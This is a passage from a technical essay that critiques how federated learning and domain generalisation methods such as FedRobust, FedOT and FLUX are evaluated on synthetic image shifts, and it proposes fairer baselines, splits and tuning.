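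A client with $m$ images can estimate both. Let $\bar x_i$ and $\hat\sigma_i$ be the mean and standard deviation that pixel $i$ would have had in those images without the shift. Standardising the shifted images gives

$$\frac{x'_i - \bar x'_i}{\hat\sigma'_i} = \frac{s_i x_i + z_i - (s_i\bar x_i + z_i)}{s_i\hat\sigma_i} = \frac{x_i - \bar x_i}{\hat\sigma_i}.$$

The gain and the offset drop out exactly, even with few images. The remaining error comes from sampling, because $\bar x_i$ and $\hat\sigma_i$ describe the client's $m$ images and not the whole population. If pixel values are roughly Gaussian, the mean is off by about $1/\sqrt m$ standard deviations and the standard deviation by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{2m}$. Together they give

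$$\text{root-mean-square error} \approx \sqrt{\frac1m + \frac1{2m}} = \sqrt{\frac{3}{2m}}.$$

With 50 images per client, the smallest setting of Farnia and colleagues, the error left after correction is 0.17 of a pixel's standard deviation, or about 11 of the 255 brightness steps on CIFAR-10. It falls to 0.12 with 100 images and 0.055 with 500. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the uncorrected shift moves a typical pixel value by about four standard deviations, so a correction estimated from even 50 images removes most of it. Subtracting only the mean image would leave the gains in place and an error of about 0.32 standard deviations.

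These figures are calculated errors in pixel values, and their effect on accuracy would have to be measured. The errors at neighbouring pixels are correlated because neighbouring pixels in photographs are. The correction therefore leaves a faint, smooth shading that is the same in all of a client's images, and a classifier may handle that better or worse than independent noise.

Pixels near the edge of an MNIST digit are almost always black, so many of them have a standard deviation of zero across a sample of 50 images. Setting those pixels to zero avoids division by zero.

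The approach doesn't extend to dense maps, which would require a full covariance matrix. An estimate from 50 images has rank at most 49, but the data has 3,072 dimensions.

### Removing colour and adding rotations

The simple correction for Colored MNIST, whose colours mislead the classifier, is to discard colour. The usual greyscale formula doesn't fully do this, because it turns a stroke pixel of 0.8 into 0.24 if the digit is red and 0.47 if it is green, so a network can still infer the colour from the brightness. Adding the channels gives 0.8 for both. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) builds the dataset with only two channels, one for each colour, so adding them recovers the original digit exactly.

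Discarding colour gives a rule that works in every domain, but this step is not invertible and raises the Bayes error in each one. Shape alone gives an error of 25%, and a classifier that also used the domain's colour rule could do better.

Converting the images to grey sets a high baseline. In the experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) scored 17.1% in the test domain on colour images and 73.0% on grey ones. Their own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain, and it reached 66.9%. IRM had the harder task of learning from the data that colour was unreliable, so scoring below 73.0% doesn't make it a failure. But a method with built-in knowledge about colour should be compared with the 73.0%.

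*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) uses a learned model to recolour digits, for example turning a red 5 green, and trains the classifier to give the same answer for both versions. The method averaged 68.5% over the three domains, nearly thirty points above every baseline. Without colour, the three domains are identical, so a greyscale network should score about 73% on each. Much of the thirty-point lead may therefore come from access to the colour change.

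Randomly recolouring the training images, which might seem equivalent to removing colour, has given mixed results. In *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021), ordinary training with random colours never exceeded 50% accuracy on the test domain. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) reports more success on Colored MNIST, where its selection procedure chose hue changes and translations, which weakened the link between colour and label. One possible reason for the failure in the 2021 paper is that training kept the original images alongside the recoloured ones. If the new colours are mostly neither red nor green, nearly every red or green digit is still an original, and its colour predicts the label as well as before. Replacing the originals with copies coloured red or green with equal probability would remove the cue.

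Rotated digits can be turned back if the angle is known. Otherwise, the usual correction is to train on digits rotated by many angles. Some training images will then resemble the test images, although this doesn't undo the shift. The augmentation should use the same interpolation and fill for empty corners as the test, or the training and test images will still differ in those respects.

Most of the knowledge about the test enters through the choice of angles. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) studied a similar dependence using ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Augmentations that resembled the test corruptions reduced the error, and several recent methods were significantly less robust to corruptions chosen to look unlike those in the benchmark.

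### What the test client has to supply

Strict domain generalisation allows greyscale conversion and augmentation, but not standardising images with the test client's own statistics. In personalised federated learning, each client has its own training images, so all these corrections are available.

| Shift | Correction | Unlabelled images needed from the test client | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
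| Known invertible map | Apply the inverse | None | Clipping or coarse rounding has destroyed information |
| Gain and offset per channel | Standardise each channel | A representative sample, or just the test image if each image is standardised separately | Clients photograph different things, or overall brightness and tint matter |
| Gain and offset per pixel | Standardise each pixel | Dozens or more | The sample is small or unrepresentative |
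| Swap of red and blue | Average the channels | None | The task needs colour |
| Colour tied to the label | Add the channels | None | The task needs colour |
| Unknown rotation | Augment the training images | None | The angle was left out of training, or it changes the label |

A sample can be unrepresentative only because its mix of labels is different. A client with mostly aeroplanes has a bluer mean image than a client with mostly frogs, and standardising would correct for the blue of the sky as if the camera had caused it.

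### One shared model with a description of each client

*Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (Rickard Brännvall, March 2026) gives the network a summary of each client's data and leaves the network to learn the correction. To produce the summary, the client joins each training image to its label, coded as a row of zeros with a single 1, and computes the covariance of the combined data. It keeps the 32 largest eigenvalues, which measure how much the data varies along its main directions. For CIFAR images, the client uses features from a separate network instead of raw pixels. A single shared classifier then receives the 32 numbers along with the features of each image.

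The study covers 97 configurations and compares this model with seven baselines, including FedAvg and a separate model for each true group of clients. Some of the accuracies are:

| Difference between groups | FedAvg | One model per true group | Shared model with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits at four quarter turns | 94.0% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Pictures of clothes at four quarter turns | 78.9% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
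| Digits at some clients, clothes at others | 93.9% | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, five different ways of numbering the classes | 28.2% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two labelling rules and two mixes of objects | 75.4% | 89.1% | 92.0% |

The shared model nearly matches the separate models on rotation and beats them in the last two rows. Part of its advantage in those rows may come from training on all the images, since with five groups each separate model trains on only a fifth of them.

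These scores are weaker evidence for simple statistics than they look, because the statistics contain no systematic information about two of the shifts. A quarter turn only reorders the pixels. If $P$ is the matrix that reorders them, the covariance matrix $C$ becomes $PCP^{\top}$, which has the same eigenvalues. Renumbering the classes reorders the label columns in the same way. Clients in all the groups therefore have the same 32 numbers, apart from chance differences between samples.

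The numbers can still work as client identifiers. Each client has a different sample of images, so its eigenvalues differ slightly from the others', and Brännvall magnifies these small differences by rescaling the eigenvalues across clients. The test uses the same clients with the same 32 numbers, so the network can learn which numbering of the classes belongs to which client. It must do something like this to reach 78.8%, because the numbering can't be inferred from the images. With two numberings, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.6% with 10 clients to 68.8% with 200, while separate models stayed near 79%. That fits the explanation, since the network had many more clients to tell apart, though smaller samples per client may also have contributed.

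For rotation, the gain may also come from central training, because the model with statistics, unlike FedAvg, trained on all the images in one place. A network trained centrally without the statistics might do much better than FedAvg's 78.9% on clothes, because it could learn all four orientations from the images, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline. Central training also helps to explain why small clients didn't appear to hurt the method in many tests, since splitting the same images among more clients doesn't reduce the central training set.

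Brännvall states that the method matched or beat the separate models in 95 of the 97 configurations and fell short by 3.5 and 8.5 points in the other two. The appendix includes a larger shortfall, 10.3 points, for the renumbered CIFAR-10 classes with 200 clients. In the test that combines labelling rules and mixes of objects, the method was 3.9 points behind with 200 clients.

The study didn't test gains, offsets or colour changes, but the same algebra can be used to predict which of them would change the eigenvalues of raw pixels. Client B's gain of 0.8 would change them because it multiplies pixel variances by 0.64. Its offset of 20 changes no variance, and a swap of red and blue only reorders the pixel values, so neither would change the eigenvalues. Comparing the mean of each channel would detect both in most collections.

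Two controls would show how much the statistics contribute. Giving each client 32 random numbers would test whether an identifier is enough, and central training with no client information would measure the benefit of pooling. A test on new clients would be more demanding, because a new client would need labelled images to compute its numbers, and for a quarter turn those numbers would not indicate the angle.

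## Comparing a method designed for the shift with methods that are not

FedRobust and FedOT, the methods behind the affine recipes of 2020 and 2022, both assume that each client distorts all its images with one map from a known family. In the papers that introduced them, both won by wide margins on shifts that fit this assumption, mostly against methods that don't make it. Such a margin can come from the method's idea, from its built-in knowledge of the shift, or from poorly chosen settings for the competing methods.

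### FedRobust and the worst-case map

Reisizadeh and colleagues train one shared classifier to withstand the most harmful affine map that each client could have. With $n$ clients and $m$ images per client, the problem is

$$\min_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\lVert\Lambda_i-I\rVert_F\le\epsilon_1,\ \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon_2}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \ell\big(f_w(\Lambda_i x_{ij}+\delta_i),\,y_{ij}\big).$$

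The inner maximisation picks the worst map for each client, and the outer minimisation picks the weights $w$ that do best against all these maps. FedRobust replaces the two limits with a penalty on the map's size, $\lambda(\lVert\Lambda_i-I\rVert_F^2+\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2^2)$. Solving the inner problem fully at every step would be slow, so the algorithm alternates:

1. Each client changes its map slightly, in the direction that raises its penalised loss.
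2. The client then changes the weights slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss on the distorted images.
3. After a set number of these updates, the server averages the clients' weights. The maps stay on the clients.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, clients took two steps on the map for each step on the weights, with a step size of $1/(2\lambda)$. That step size has a side effect. If $G$ is the gradient of the average loss with respect to $\Lambda$, one step gives

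$$\Lambda + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\big(G - 2\lambda(\Lambda - I)\big) = I + \frac{G}{2\lambda}.$$

The old map cancels out, so it affects the new one only through the point at which the client computes $G$. Training makes 100 passes over the data in 10,000 iterations, which implies batches of 50 images per client. FedRobust therefore trains against something closer to a new map for every 50 images than to one fixed distortion per device. A map fitted to so few images can harm them more, so the distortions in training are more harmful than the camera differences that motivate the method would suggest.

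The experiment used three types of network and 10 clients with 5,000 images each. It compared FedRobust with FedAvg and two forms of adversarial training, FGM and PGD, in which clients add a separate harmful perturbation to every image. FGM finds the perturbation in one gradient step, and PGD takes ten. FedRobust did best in most comparisons and improved on FedAvg by as much as 54%.

In training, the clients' maps were random and too small to see, but the test used the most harmful map that a search could find. The 54% therefore measures resistance to an adversary who can compute the classifier's gradients. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the result as a loss of performance "in a new test user", but no test client received a new random map. Such a map would probably have barely reduced FedAvg's accuracy, because the client's images would look the same as everyone else's. To test generalisation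 to new clients, a researcher would have to make the random maps strong enough that FedAvg loses noticeable accuracy, and keep some of them out of training.

The comparison with PGD has a different weakness, which is that the methods used perturbations of different sizes. Reisizadeh and colleagues limited the FGM and PGD perturbations to 5% of the average image length. In the test, a matrix of norm 0.4 can move a client's images by about 22% of their length if, as assumed earlier, their most common pattern holds 30% of the energy. For FedRobust, the researchers tried six values of $\lambda$ and kept the one whose maps had a squared size closest to 10% of the images' mean squared length, which for an offset alone means a movement of 32%.

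Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that PGD did worse because perturbations of single images can't capture affine shifts. But training against perturbations up to a given size covers every affine map that changes each image by less than that, so PGD's perturbations may have been too small. Running PGD with several size limits, up to about 30%, would show which explanation is right.

FedRobust also matched FGM and PGD in almost all cases when each image was perturbed separately, a shift it was not designed for. It trained about four times faster than PGD, which is consistent with its needing three gradient calculations per update instead of eleven.

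*On the Generalization of Wasserstein Robust Federated Learning* (2022) also calls an attack a distribution shift. Its test applies ordinary PGD perturbations to the images of 20% to 80% of clients. The comparison is fairer in one respect, because it includes a version of the new method, WAFL, trained at the same perturbation level as the adversarially trained methods. With 80% of clients under attack, WAFL kept nearly 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. FedAvg with adversarial training came closest, while two methods that only change each client's weight in the average did much worse. FedAvg without adversarial training lost the most accuracy. The methods trained on perturbed images thus did better than those that were not, as expected when the training resembles the test.

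### FedOT and the learned correction

FedOT, proposed by Farnia and colleagues, learns to undo each client's map rather than making one classifier withstand every map. It assumes that client $i$ has an invertible correction $\psi_i$ after which images and labels follow the same distribution at every client. The client's personal classifier, $f_w(\psi_i(x))$, corrects the image and then applies the shared classifier $f_w$.

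Training has to find the corrections and the classifier together. The objective is

$$\min_{w,\,\psi_1,\dots,\psi_n}\ \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\ell\big(f_w(\psi_i(x_{ij})),\,y_{ij}\big) + \lambda\, W_c\big(P_{\psi_1(X_1)},\dots,P_{\psi_n(X_n)}\big),$$

where $W_c$ is the cost of moving all the clients' corrected images to one common distribution. It is zero when the corrected distributions already coincide. Computing it directly is impractical, so Farnia and colleagues use a duality theorem to turn it into a contest. Each client gets a scoring function $\phi_i$, and the scores of all clients must add up to zero at every possible image. Training adjusts the scores to expose differences between clients, and adjusts the corrections to remove those differences.

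Farnia and colleagues chose the form of each correction to suit the correct map, which is affine for the test with a gain and an offset per pixel and piecewise affine for the recoloured digits. In the affine test, the corrections are $\psi_i(x) = \Theta_i x + \theta_i$ and the scoring functions are quadratic. The average of a quadratic function depends only on means and second moments, so the transport term is satisfied once those agree. Many maps meet that condition, as the last section showed for covariances, so the labels are needed to choose among them, through the classification loss. For the recoloured digits, the corrections are small ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

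The experiments compare FedOT with FedAvg and three methods that personalise the shared model. L-FedAvg continues training the final FedAvg model for 500 steps on each client. FedMI averages each client's own model with the shared one. Fed-FOMAML uses meta-learning to train a shared model that adapts well after a little local training. The table gives the AlexNet results for 100 clients, using the better of two communication schedules for each method. The last column gives the margin for a second network, InceptionNet.

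| Shift | Images per client | FedOT | FedAvg | Best baseline | Margin, points | Relative gain | Margin with InceptionNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine, MNIST | 50 | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 15.0 | 21% | 5.8 |
| Affine, MNIST | 100 | 95.6% | 78.4% | 81.0% | 14.6 | 18% | 3.0 |
| Affine, MNIST | 500 | 97.0% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 8.0 | 9% | 4.4 |
| Affine, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 42.2% | 22.8% | 22.8% | 19.4 | 85% | 21.2 |
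| Affine, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 51.6% | 26.4% | 31.4% | 20.2 | 64% | 24.6 |
| Affine, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 63.0% | 37.2% | 46.4% | 16.6 | 36% | 22.8 |
| Colour, MNIST | 50 | 88.6% | 75.8% | 75.8% | 12.8 | 17% | 7.6 |
| Colour, MNIST | 500 | 97.4% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 2.8 | 3% | 2.8 |

Farnia and colleagues state that FedOT's margin with AlexNet was above 15% in six of the eight settings. This is correct for relative gains, but in percentage points only the three CIFAR-10 margins exceed 15, and a fourth is exactly 15.0. Relative gains look most impressive when accuracy is low, and the classifier with the 85% gain still misclassifies more than half its images.

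FedOT's margins over the baselines on MNIST also depend on the network. With 100 images per client, switching to InceptionNet lowered FedOT's accuracy from 95.6% to 83.2%, while the best baseline's accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10, FedOT has a large lead with both networks.

Every accuracy in the two published tables is a multiple of 0.2 points, which is consistent with testing on 500 images. If so, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 2.2 points. The CIFAR-10 margins are much too large to be due to chance, but a 3-point margin is weak evidence without repeated runs.

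### Knowledge, parameters and missing baselines

| | FedRobust | FedOT |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in knowledge of the shift | One affine map per client, close to the identity | One correction per client, from the right family |
| Client-specific parameters at test time | None, because the maps serve only in training | A correction with up to 9.4 million numbers on CIFAR-10 |
| Labelled images needed from the test client | None | 50, 100 or 500 |
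| Baselines with the same knowledge | None | None |
| Missing baselines | Random affine augmentation, PGD with larger limits, subtraction of the client's mean image | Standardisation of each pixel by client, FedBN, an affine layer without the transport term, purely local training |

The figure of 9.4 million assumes a full matrix, as the formula for $\psi_i$ suggests. A hundred clients would then have 944 million correction parameters in total, compared with about 60 million in the original AlexNet. This seems hard to reconcile with FedOT's own theory, which predicts a benefit from all $mn$ images together when the classifier's complexity is greater than $n$ times the combined complexity of one correction and one scoring function. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to complexity, but a diagonal matrix would meet this condition far more easily, since it would need just 6,144 numbers per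 client, and it could still undo the shift.

Client-specific parameters alone don't explain FedOT's lead, because L-FedAvg personalises every weight and still scores lower. But L-FedAvg's setting of 500 extra steps seems poorly suited to small clients. At the batch size of 20 that Farnia and colleagues report, a client with 50 images would go through its data 200 times. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the extra steps lowered accuracy for these clients from 22.8% to 17.8%, whereas clients with 500 images gained 1.8 points. Farnia and colleagues describe tuning the step sizes and the penalty for FedOT but don't describe any tuning for the other methods.

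Farnia and colleagues do not compare FedOT with FedAvg trained on images that each client has standardised pixel by pixel, the correction described in the last section. Of the missing baselines, this is the one most likely to reduce FedOT's lead. They also cite FedBN, a weaker baseline for this shift, but do not test it.

The colour test has an equally simple correction. A client can change its most common colour to black, average the three channels of each remaining pixel and divide by the largest average. This recovers the original digit almost exactly, and FedAvg could then train on ordinary MNIST.

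A further control would give every client an affine first layer and train it with the classification loss alone, which amounts to setting FedOT's $\lambda$ to zero. If this control matched FedOT, then FedOT's lead would come from the layer and not from optimal transport. The comparison also omits purely local training, although Farnia and colleagues themselves call it an important baseline for personalised methods.

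For FedRobust, the obvious informed baseline is FedAvg with random affine augmentation, where clients apply a new random map to each training image. This baseline would probably do poorly against a worst-case search, since random maps rarely fall in the most harmful direction, but it could do as well as FedRobust on new random clients. Subtracting the client's mean image is another defence that takes little compute, if unlabelled test images are available. It exactly cancels any offset shared by the client's images, even one chosen by an adversary, so only the matrix part of the affine map remains to defend against.

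(A newer method has the same name. The FedOT in *Generalized and Personalized Federated Learning with Black-Box Foundation Models via Orthogonal Transformations* (2025) applies orthogonal transformations and has no connection with these results.)

### What a matched test can prove

Farnia and colleagues openly present FedOT as a method for learners who have some prior knowledge of the type of shift, and they acknowledge that meta-learning methods have done well on shifts without a known structure. Learners can realistically have such knowledge. For example, a company that sells one model of camera may know that its units differ mainly in gain and offset, and it should use that knowledge.

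A matched test is also a fair way to check that a method's mechanism works. FedOT has to find 100 corrections and a classifier at once, from as few as 50 images per client, by solving a min-max problem that might not have converged to anything useful. If it had failed with exactly the right family of corrections, there would be little point in trying it on anything harder. The test shows that the mechanism works, but not that FedAvg or Fed-FOMAML is a worse choice for someone who doesn't know the shift.

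A later relative of FedOT gives some idea of what happens when the match is less exact. Berardini, Pastore and Murino (2026), in *Distribution Alignment for One-Shot Federated Learning via Optimal Transport*, calculate an affine correction directly from means and covariances, with no training. A client with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ moves towards a common mean $\mu_b$ and covariance $\Sigma_b$ through

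$$T_k(z) = A_k(z - \mu_k) + \mu_b, \qquad A_k = \Sigma_b^{1/2}\big(\Sigma_b^{1/2}\Sigma_k\Sigma_b^{1/2}\big)^{-1/2}\Sigma_b^{1/2}.$$

Here $z$ is a vector of features from a pretrained network, not an image. The correction is applied to these features before an existing method. Each method runs on the same features with and without the correction, so the comparison isolates the correction's effect.

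On Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles, each client held one style. When every client had the same mix of labels, the correction barely changed the average accuracy of three methods (+0.06, +0.04 and −0.05 points), but it added 7.9, 0.7 and 6.6 points when the clients also had very different mixes of labels. Even then, applying the full correction lowered the accuracy of the best method, which scored 84.4% without the correction, 85.1% with 40% of it and 80.1% with all of it. An affine correction that is exact for a synthetic gain can therefore fail to improve accuracy when the clients differ in artistic style.

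### When the training images resemble the test

Data augmentation can also match a method to the shift without any explicit model of it. Researchers usually guard against this by removing the test corruptions from the training augmentations, but Mintun showed in 2021 that this isn't enough. Overlaying several shifted copies of an image makes it look blurred, and networks trained on such images did well on motion blur even though it was never applied to the training images.

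To measure such overlap, Mintun describes an operation $t$ by its average effect on the features of a trained network, $f(t) = \mathbb E_x[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)]$. The distance from a set of sampled augmentations $\mathcal A$ to a corruption $c$ is then

$$d = \min_{a\in\mathcal A}\ \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb E_c[f(c)]\big\rVert.$$

The formula uses the distance to the nearest augmentation rather than the average one because a few similar training images are enough to keep error low. In a mixture of two augmentations, error on one of them stayed low until its share of the training images was almost zero. Across 512 augmentation schemes, this distance predicted error well for most CIFAR-10 corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15. Brightness was an exception, so the distance may predict error poorly for simple gains and offsets.

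Mintun then built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark. The two sets were about equally hard for a network with ordinary training, whose error was 57.7% on the new set and 58.1% on ImageNet-C. The table shows how much each augmentation method reduced the error on each set.

| Augmentation method | Reduction on ImageNet-C, points | Reduction on dissimilar corruptions, points |
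|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of operations) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (overlaid simple operations) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on the standard benchmark, but Patch Gaussian loses seven eighths of its benefit on the new corruptions, while AugMix loses only two fifths. Five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, which makes it unlikely that the new set is just harder for all models.

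Later work has found more transfer in some cases and very little in others. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023), training on a combination of random noise types improved robustness to most corruptions other than pixel noise. Training on a single type generally helped on CIFAR but not on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023), training on images altered to evade content filters produced large gains on only a few ImageNet-C corruptions, mainly noise.

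Many tests still hold out corruptions that closely resemble the training ones. *BIRD* (2025), a method for transferring robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C and tests the second on four others. Two of those four, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, resemble the Gaussian noise and defocus blur used in training. Mintun had already warned that these four corruptions are too similar to the rest to serve as an independent check.

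For large pretrained models, the overlap may come from the pretraining data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web image collections already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to models trained on them. They designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. To check that the altered images were still recognisable, they trained a large model on the exact distortions. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on images redrawn as vertical lines, while accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. A gap of 35 or 40 points between two methods can therefore arise because only one trained on the test distortion.

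### Designing a fair comparison

A comparison is easier to interpret if it includes shifts at several distances from the method's assumption. For FedOT with affine corrections on CIFAR-10, a suitable set would be:

| Shift | Relation to the method | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing to correct | Does the method cost accuracy when clients are alike? |
| Gain and offset per pixel | Exact match | Does the mechanism work? |
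| Swap of red and blue | Affine, but far from the identity | Can training find a distant correction? |
| Gamma of 0.6 or 1.4 | Not affine | Does an approximate correction help? |
| A new random gain for every image | No single map per client | What happens when the main assumption fails? |

The shifts should be about equally hard for a method not designed for any of them. Mintun chose severities so that a network with ordinary training had a similar error on the old and new corruptions, and a researcher can do the same here with FedAvg. Otherwise, a smaller lead on a mismatched shift may only mean that the shift was mild. For example, the researcher can move the two gamma values further from 1 until FedAvg's accuracy falls as much as it does under the affine shift.

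For a comparison with equal information, each method needs a baseline that uses the same knowledge of the shift and the same data. FedAvg alone is the right baseline for a method that uses no knowledge of the shift. For a method that uses the family of maps but no data from the test client, the baseline should be FedAvg with random maps from that family as augmentation. FedOT uses both the family of maps and labelled images from each client, so its baselines should be standardisation by client and an affine layer with ordinary training. If the methods start from pretrained networks, they should all start from the same one.

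Equal tuning means trying the same number of settings for every method and scoring them on validation images from the training clients. The ranges must be wide enough that the best setting doesn't sit at the edge, which for PGD means trying perturbations as large as the changes made by the test maps. Computation also needs a limit, because equal numbers of training rounds, as in the WAFL experiments, still favour methods that do more work per round. FedOT takes ten steps on its scoring functions for every step on its classifier, so a rival allowed the same number of gradient calculations could train for longer or try more settings.

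Each run should draw new client maps and new starting weights, and the researcher should test every method on the same maps within a run. The researcher can then calculate, for each client, the specialised method's lead in percentage points over a baseline that also uses knowledge of the shift, and report the average and spread of that lead for each shift. If FedOT beats FedAvg by 20 points on the affine shift but beats standardisation by only one, most of its lead over FedAvg comes from knowledge of the shift, and a practitioner who has that knowledge can use standardisation, which is simpler.

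## Splitting the data and tuning without using the test shift

The data used for testing and tuning can affect a comparison as much as the choice of baselines. On one benchmark described below, a method scores either 10.1% or 65.2% in the same test domain, depending only on how researchers choose its settings.

### Which clients to test on

Suppose that each training client multiplies its pixel values by its own random gain between 0.5 and 1.5. A researcher can then test the classifier on three sets of images:

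- new images from the training clients, with gains that the classifier has already met
- images from new clients, whose gains come from the same range
- images from clients with a different kind of change, such as a swap of red and blue.

Yuan and colleagues separate the first two with a three-way split. They hold out some of the clients, such as 20%, and then some of each remaining client's images. Earlier federated studies typically did only one of these, which isn't enough to measure the participation gap. In the table, this gap is the difference between the last two columns.

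| Accuracy | Training images | New images, same clients | New clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| EMNIST digits and letters | 91.8% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 83.3% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |

The participation gaps are only 0.7 to 3.0 points, but on the digits the error rate nearly triples, from 0.4% to 1.1%. Training centrally on the pooled data left similar gaps, so federated averaging is not the main cause. The EMNIST clients are real writers, but CIFAR photographs have no natural owners, so Yuan and colleagues had to construct the clients. They used features from a pretrained network to group similar photographs within each class, then combined matching groups from different classes into clients.

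The gap tends to shrink as more clients take part in training. Including more clients helps even if the total number of training images stays fixed. On the EMNIST digits, training on 8 images from each of 80% of the writers gave better accuracy on new clients than training on 128 images from each of 5%.

Yuan and colleagues also suggest why the gap nearly disappears when researchers divide images among clients by label. A client with only 3s and 7s still has digits by many writers, so a few such clients cover most of the handwriting in the population. The same reasoning applies to synthetic maps. If the only maps are four quarter turns, a handful of training clients will cover them all, and a new client's map will already have appeared in training. No two clients share a map, however, if every pixel has its own random gain. Testing on new clients is therefore informative only when the generator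 can produce many more maps than there are training clients.

More training clients from the same generator may not help the classifier on the third set, because the generator only varies the gains and the third set swaps colours.

### Splitting the original images first

Synthetic shifts make it easy to leak test images into training, because the same picture can appear in several domains. In the usual version of Rotated MNIST, all six domains contain the same 1,000 digits. A classifier tested at 30° has already been trained on every test digit, with its label, at 15° and 45°, so it can recognise the individual drawing instead of the kind of digit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz removed this leak from DomainBed by dividing all the MNIST digits evenly among the domains, so that each digit appears at only one angle.

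On this version, carefully tuned ERM averaged 98.0%, compared with 97.2% for the best earlier method, DIVA. Removing the leak makes the test harder, but having many more digits makes training easier, so the comparison combines two opposite effects. ERM was ahead by 2.1 points at 0° and 3.7 points at 75°, but behind by 0.1 to 0.3 points at the four middle angles. A leak would help most at those middle angles, because the training set would contain a copy of the test digit turned slightly further in each direction.

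A researcher should split the original images into training, validation and test sets before applying any maps, so that versions of the same image don't end up in different sets. Reusing images within the test set is harmless. For example, the researcher can apply a training client's map, a new client's map and a colour swap to the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. Any difference in accuracy then can't come from the choice of photographs.

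Training can also expose a model to the test shift. DomainBed's standard augmentation for photographs randomly changes colours and turns 10% of images grey, so a colour-remapping test added to DomainBed would partly repeat the training. Pretraining may also expose the model to the shift. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that an accurate test should minimise leaks from the test domain, and criticises the standard definition of the task for not specifying whether a model may start from pretrained weights.

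### When nobody knows which group a client belongs to

FLUX, the method of Fenoglio and colleagues, trains one model for each group of similar clients. Each client summarises its images by the means and variances of ten features, computed over all its images and for each class. The server groups clients with similar summaries. A client without labels can send only the overall statistics, and it receives the model of the group whose overall statistics match most closely.

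To test FLUX on changes in appearance, Fenoglio and colleagues gave each of ten clients one rotation and one colour. The test's eight levels differ in how many rotations and colours are available. The table shows the accuracy on MNIST of FLUX, FedAvg and APFL, a personalised method that combines a shared model with a local one for each client.

| Level | Rotations × colours | FedAvg | APFL, client known | APFL, client unknown | FLUX, group known | FLUX, group inferred |
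|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 1 | 86.3% | 95.1% | 83.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| 2 | 3 × 1 | 81.7% | 94.7% | 79.4% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 4 × 1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 73.2% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 4 | 5 × 1 | 73.2% | 94.3% | 70.4% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| 5 | 2 × 3 | 83.2% | 94.8% | 79.9% | 95.5% | 93.0% |
| 6 | 3 × 3 | 78.7% | 94.6% | 78.7% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| 7 | 4 × 3 | 73.3% | 94.3% | 71.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
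| 8 | 5 × 3 | 71.4% | 94.2% | 70.7% | 95.3% | 94.0% |

APFL stays within two points of FLUX when each client uses its own model. When the client is unknown, APFL loses 12 to 24 points and never beats FedAvg. Part of that loss comes from the scoring, because APFL has no rule for choosing a model for an unknown client and Fenoglio and colleagues averaged the outputs of all the clients' models. The result is a good reason not to use personalised models this way, but a designer who expected unknown clients would probably give them the shared model.

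On harder datasets, APFL beat FLUX with known clients but lost to it with unknown clients. On CIFAR-10, APFL scored 44.7% to FLUX's 38.6% with known clients, and 36.6% to 38.7% with unknown clients. On CIFAR-100, APFL's lead of 2.5 points became a deficit of 4.0. On Office-Home, whose domains are not synthetic, its lead of 4.3 points became a deficit of 2.5.

The CIFAR scores are averages over several kinds of shift. The average for known groups includes a shift in which clients swap the labels of some classes. The average for unknown groups leaves it out, because it's impossible to tell from unlabelled images which labels a client has swapped. This is why FedAvg's average on MNIST appears to improve from 80.9% to 85.6% when the groups are unknown. On CIFAR-10, FLUX's accuracy seems unchanged (38.6% with known groups and 38.7% with unknown groups), but over the three shifts that both averages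 include, it falls from 40.9% to 38.7%.

The levels are not ordered by difficulty. FedAvg's accuracy rises by ten points from level 4 to level 5 because level 5 goes back to two rotations. When the rotations are the same, the three colours lower FedAvg's accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.1 points, so the rotations account for most of the difficulty.

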